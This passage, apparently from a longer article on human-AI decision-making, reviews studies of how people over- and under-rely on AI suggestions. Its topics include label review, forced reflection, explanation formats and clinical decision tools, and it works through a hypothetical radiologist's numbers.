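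Suggestions also helped on terms that the software had marked and labelled correctly, where the median participant without suggestions got only 86% right. Levy and colleagues conclude that suggestions may be worthwhile if the hospital needs the labels themselves, but are riskier if it will use the labels to train another model.

### Checking labels from a language model

Language models now suggest labels for many kinds of text, and people check the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotations from community discussions. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

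The suggestions didn't make people faster, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about their quality. People with suggestions mostly reported more confidence in their answers, and they accepted enough suggestions to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the language models against labels that people had made with the models' help, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Reviewed labels can therefore inflate the measured performance of the model that suggested them, though the shift doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were a matter of interpretation. Specialists might resist suggestions more often than crowd workers, but the clinical study gives little reason to expect complete resistance.

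*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers by what their words reveal about them, used a more careful procedure. Annotators made their own judgement before they saw the model's label, and an expert later settled cases selected for disagreement. The model had correctly labelled some examples that people had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which it labelled "vegetarian". A model can therefore help find what people miss without influencing their first judgement. However, an expert who reviews only disagreements won't find mistakes that the annotator and the model share.

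### How missed errors return as training data

Take a hypothetical hospital whose classifier suggests labels for 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. The radiologist reviews all the labels, corrects 60 of the wrong ones, accepts the other 40 and makes no other mistakes. Her review has raised the accuracy of the labels from 90% to 96%. But the 40 remaining errors now count as confirmed by an expert, and training on them teaches the model to repeat them. (With the median clinician's acceptance rate in the study above, 17 errors would remain. With the highest rate, 58 would.)

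The 40 errors are unlikely to be random, because the radiologist probably missed the ones that looked most plausible. If many of them involve healthy patients with a metal token and a faint shadow on the lung, training on them will strengthen the link between the token and pneumonia. The updated classifier may then make the same suggestion with more confidence, and she may be even less likely to question it.

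The hospital also can't use the reviewed labels to measure the classifier's accuracy. The classifier's suggestions match the reviewed labels on 940 scans because the 40 errors the radiologist missed count as correct, so the classifier appears to be 94% accurate when it is 90% accurate. If the radiologist had accepted every suggestion without looking, it would have appeared to be 100% accurate.

The labels can make a better model look worse. Suppose a new classifier is right on 950 of the 1,000 scans, including all 40 on which the radiologist missed the old classifier's error. Measured against the reviewed labels, those 40 correct answers count as mistakes, along with the new classifier's 50 real mistakes, so it scores 91%. That is three points below the old classifier's score, although the new classifier's true accuracy is five points higher.

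### Corrections that fit only the cases in view

Even careful feedback can make a model worse if people base it on too few cases. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning training to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each participant's classifier learned from 400 reviews. The participant then went through 56 words one at a time, deciding whether the classifier should keep using each one. For every word, the software showed the classifier's F1 score with and without it on a development set, a separate group of 100 reviews used to guide changes.

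The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other reviews. The fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the participants harmed their classifiers, but it shows that the improvement they saw on screen was misleading. With only 100 reviews in the development set, removing a word can raise the score by luck, and a person who makes 56 such decisions has many chances to keep a lucky change.

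Participants relied on the score, but they relied even more on how positive or negative a word sounded, which can also mislead them. Qu, Arguello and Wang, in *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, possibly because satisfied customers write "no problems". Someone who removed the word because it sounded negative would discard useful evidence.

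Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 attempts to improve a classifier in this way and found no reliable benefit overall. The changes tended to help slightly with the smallest datasets and do more harm as the datasets grew. This fits the results for EluciDebug, where choosing words helped most when there were few labelled messages. These experiments all involved adding, removing or replacing words and phrases, so they don't show that correcting labels or masking a known shortcut has the same problem.

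A system can also waste good feedback by counting the same data twice, as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did with the AI's predictions. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017), students and researchers used sliders to say how likely each of 70 words was to help predict a product's rating. For one group, each slider started at the model's estimate, which came from the training data.

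Suppose the model gives a word an 80% chance of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1, and a user moves the slider to 90%, or 9 to 1. If she took the model's estimate into account, her own knowledge multiplied the odds by only 9/4, or 2.25. A system that treats her 90% as independent evidence counts the model's estimate twice, multiplying the odds by 9 and ending up at 97%. Daee and colleagues avoid this by dividing the user's odds by the odds she was shown and applying only the remaining factor, which gives 90% in this example.

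Without feedback, the model's mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Feedback from the 22 people who saw the model's estimates reduced it to 1.744, and correcting for double counting reduced it to 1.705. Double counting had therefore removed about 30% of the possible gain. The correction helped for all 22 people, even the ten who said they hadn't paid much attention to the model's estimates.

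### How to check an expert's corrections

The most direct check for anchoring is to have an expert label a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions. In the hypothetical hospital, a blind sample of 200 scans would estimate the classifier's accuracy to within about four percentage points. Comparing the blind labels with the reviewed ones would also show roughly how many wrong suggestions the radiologist had accepted, although the blind labels can still contain her own mistakes.

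Taking a majority vote among several experts can reduce mistakes in their corrections. If three radiologists are each right on 90% of scans and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 97.2%. But a vote does little to correct anchoring on the model's suggestions. If each radiologist sees the suggestions and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, the majority will still accept about 35%, even if their errors are independent. If they find the same wrong suggestions plausible, the vote will help even less.

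Adjudication, in which another expert settles disagreements, saves time. If each scan has two possible labels, two radiologists who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 18% of scans, so a third needs to read only those. If she is as accurate as they are, the final labels will be right 97.2% of the time, the same as if all three had read every scan. Some disagreements have no clear answer, though, and it may be better to record the uncertainty on those scans than to force a choice.

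To catch corrections that harm other cases, the hospital needs a test set whose results the radiologist hasn't seen. Daee and colleagues point out that a validation set effectively becomes training data once people change the model in response to its results. If the radiologist adjusts her masks until the test score rises, the hospital needs new test scans.

The blind sample can serve as this test set if the hospital keeps it out of training and doesn't show the results to the people correcting the model. If two people independently read each of 200 scans, and a third reads those they disagree on, that would take about 436 readings, less than half the number in the original review.

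## What reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance?

In experiments, people and AI working together have not, on average, done better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and provided 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

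People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The size of the gap depended on the task and on who was more skilled at it:

| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
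| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as our radiologist does when she accepts or rejects "pneumonia". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is estimated from only 34 comparisons and isn't reliably different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is significant.

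Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of skill with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. However, they compared the combined score with the better of the two solo scores, chosen after seeing the results. This is a demanding standard, because when people and AI are about equally good, the higher score will partly reflect luck.

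Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. This is decent evidence that the shortfall persists with newer systems, but weak evidence that it has grown.

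In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers report no such link for the stricter comparison. That pattern would appear if people simply followed a good AI more often.

### Why a fall in over-reliance proves little

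These averages don't separate over-reliance from under-reliance, and a remedy for one can easily cause the other. Take the radiologist who read 100 scans in the section on measurement. Suppose the hospital adds a red banner to every score, warning that the AI can be wrong, and the banner makes her half as willing to change her mind, whatever the advice:

| | Without the banner | With the banner |
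|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 65% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 75% |

The banner prevented two mistakes and caused seven, so it would be worthwhile only if each mistake it prevented did more than 3.5 times as much harm as each one it caused. A study that measured only over-reliance would find that the banner had halved it, but would miss the seven mistakes it caused. If the banner had prevented the same two mistakes without leading her to reject any correct advice, her accuracy would have risen to 82%.

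### Making people think before they follow advice

One remedy is to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three with a simulated AI. In one, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

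The 199 participants were crowd workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient, with the three forced-reflection designs combined. The middle column combines two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately:

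| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced agreement with wrong advice by 16 percentage points, and people found the right ingredient more often in those cases, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of meals. Because people did better on those meals but their overall accuracy hardly changed, their accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from rounded figures. This suggests that forced reflection worked partly like the banner, by making people more sceptical of all advice.

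This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, in which answering first changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them decide when to follow it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

Participants rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though not significantly. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's work, whereas answering first would take little extra time if she already writes down her own reading.

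Forced reflection may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right more often with forced reflection (11% versus 2%), while others showed no significant gain (6% versus 3%). But when only the choice of ingredient was scored, both groups improved by similar amounts.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

People are more likely to check an answer if checking takes less effort than working it out themselves. Suppose a radiologist's software reports that a nodule has grown. If it explains this with a paragraph about growing nodules, she still has to measure both scans herself. If it instead draws its two measurements on the scans, she can see within seconds whether the lines are in the right place. Their placement gives her a reason to accept or reject the answer, so showing the measurements could reduce both over-reliance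 and under-reliance.

In the earlier example, catching one error took nearly seven hours of second readings. If each check took 15 seconds instead of ten minutes and revealed as many errors, catching one would take ten minutes.

People verify an answer only when the effort is low enough, according to a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues cited in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Lim, Shin and Hong also cite Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Many explanations can't be used this way. For example, a heatmap that highlights a patch of the lungs leaves the radiologist to diagnose the patch herself.

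Lim and colleagues compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, some with an error that the researchers had inserted:

| Format | Preferred overall | Errors reported in correct reasoning | Inserted errors located |
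|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Missing an inserted error resembles over-reliance, and reporting an error in correct reasoning resembles under-reliance. Plain steps did best on both measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, got only two more votes than plain steps and did badly on both measures. Schröppel's participants also preferred structured steps but didn't get better at finding mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't choose a format by asking people which one they like.

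The ranking is uncertain. The 50 participants were divided between correct and faulty reasoning, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three people. They also saw the same problem six times and could find an error by comparing formats, which someone who receives a single answer can't do.

### Stated uncertainty and sources

A confidence score could also reduce both errors if it were low on wrong answers and high on right ones, because the radiologist would then know which advice to examine. In practice, this benefit has been hard to find. Buçinca and colleagues included the AI's percentage confidence in one of their ordinary designs, alongside the explanation, whenever the AI was uncertain. The results did not differ significantly from those with the explanation alone. Confidence scores also don't help radiologists spot errors the AI makes with high confidence, such as the one on the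 scan with the metal token.

Software can instead measure how closely a case resembles the training data. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of skin-cancer software, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed participants both a melanoma score and a reliability score. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but 11 for reliability, a sign that it was unlike the training data. Every participant saw both scores, so the study can't show whether the reliability score helped. Such a score might also miss the token, because tokens were common in the classifier's training data.

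Sources work by making an answer easier to check. If a language model recommends a drug and links to the guideline, a doctor can read the relevant line. That takes time, and if she doesn't do it, the link may only make the answer look better supported. In 2025, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied explanations, sources and inconsistencies in language models' answers. Lim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers. This is a reason to test sources separately from the explanations around them.

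### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether people calibrate their trust in a model better if they learn about its limits before using it. In the study, 418 lay people in the UK each judged 15 of a model's predictions about skin lesions. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The last group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

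Only this last disclosure had a reliable effect, and it was small and inconsistent. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but it made no difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers accounted for earlier attitudes and experience. It also significantly changed how well trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance on three of six measures, which included accuracy.

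Calibration didn't detectably improve over the 15 cases either. The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust in individual predictions was, compared with about 3% for what they had learned beforehand. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system matters more than information about it. But the 31% partly reflects how calibration is measured. Even if everyone had rated their trust at 70% for every case, their ratings would have been closer to the truth for some sets than for others. The set accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a better guide to how much people noticed.

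The study recorded ratings, not decisions, so it can't show an effect on over-reliance or under-reliance. The disclosed limit was also hard to use, because nobody can tell from a single image whether a slight blur would change the prediction. A warning that the classifier often fails on scans with a metal token would give a radiologist something to look for. It would take her a minute to read, but somebody has to discover the fault first.

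General disclaimers are even easier to add, but they seem to achieve little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), they had no useful effect on 52 mostly young and highly educated respondents. That study also relied on ratings and didn't measure whether people had read the disclaimers.

### Adjusting trust during use

A warning might work better if it appeared only when the user trusted the system too much. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes an experimental chatbot built on this principle. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether she accepts each answer. The other estimates how trustworthy the system is, from notes that a hidden observer makes during the session. If the trust score is higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, the chatbot classifies this as over-trust and shows a warning to check the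 output carefully. The observer can also have the chatbot explain or correct an answer.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. When the warning about over-trust was the only intervention, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same 21 out of 26 times.

Corrections seem much more effective, at least partly because of how the software scores them. There were only nine, and the software counts each one as evidence in the system's favour, so all nine raised the system's score by design. Six happened during over-trust, and the gap between the system's score and the user's estimated trust narrowed in all six. But her estimated trust rose in three of those six cases, which is the wrong direction if she already trusted the system too much. In one session, a correction raised the system's score to 0.730 while the user's stayed at 0.695, so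 the gap closed without any change in her trust.

This would be an improvement if the corrected answers deserved more trust, but the system's score reflects the observer's judgement rather than a measurement of the answers. The score also started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general benchmark, so every session began with apparent under-trust. Ding and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim to show cause and effect. Their study is useful mainly as a warning that software can appear to calibrate a user's trust by raising its own rating.

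The interruptions also burdened participants, who rated every answer on four scales. Some said that having to repeat or rephrase a request made the chatbot seem less logical.

### Interactive tools tested with clinicians

Clinicians have tested tools that let them question a prediction instead of just reading an explanation. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied AICare, which predicts the risk of death for dialysis patients and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It plots the patient's risk over time, and clinicians can select a laboratory value to see how it changed alongside the risk. Thirteen nephrology staff and students and three obstetricians each assessed five patients with AICare and five without:

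| | Without AICare | With AICare | Participants | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0–100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | Yes |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | No |
| Seconds per patient | 113 | 118 | 12 | No |

The accuracy figures come from 40 assessments in each condition, so the ten-point gain is four assessments. The model alone was right on 80% of the same patients. Senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while junior clinicians fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was significant, and there were only five seniors and three juniors. In screen recordings, seniors examined the charts more often than juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the AI's logic, which is plausible, but the recordings included only three juniors.

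The study doesn't report separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, but the clinicians' confidence rose significantly without a significant rise in accuracy, which is a reason for caution. The extra detail also made the display more complicated, and several users described the risk chart as messy or overwhelming when it showed many values at once.

In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) had seventeen clinicians judge patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using two versions of the same tool. One version gave a fixed summary of the factors behind each prediction, while the other let clinicians explore the model in several ways. With each version, they saw two patients with correct predictions and one with a wrong prediction.

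Accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive version, a difference of one judgement out of 51. With both, clinicians moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Eleven clinicians (65%) appropriately resisted the wrong prediction with the summary, and eight (47%) did so with the interactive version.

The whole difference came from clinicians with less intensive-care experience. By the published percentages, five of these ten resisted the wrong prediction with the summary, but only two did with the interactive version. Six of the seven more experienced clinicians resisted it with both. These numbers are too small to establish that interactive tools mislead novices, but they don't suggest that exploring a model protects them from its errors.

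The interactive version also took longer, required more mental effort and scored lower for usability (71 out of 100, against 86). Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend showing a simple summary first and offering the interactive features on request. Their participants proposed this design, but the study didn't test it.

### Dividing the work in advance

All of these remedies leave the radiologist to decide, scan by scan, whether to follow the classifier. A hospital could instead divide the work between her and the classifier. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did anything similar, and their average effect was positive but not significant (g = 0.22). In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work did significantly better than the others against the stricter standard. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also have differed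 in other ways.

Suppose a classifier is right on 48 of the 50 scans where it is most confident and on 32 of the other 50, while a radiologist working alone gets 35 right in each half. If the classifier handles the confident half and the radiologist reads the rest without its advice, together they get 83 of the 100 scans right (48 + 35). The classifier alone would get 80 right and the radiologist alone 70, and dividing the scans this way also halves the number she has to read.

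The drawback is that nobody checks the half of the scans the model is confident about. A healthy patient with a metal token and a score of 0.95 would get a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the radiologist couldn't correct the fault because she would never see the scan. A hospital that divides the work this way would still need her to read a random sample of the scans it no longer sends her.
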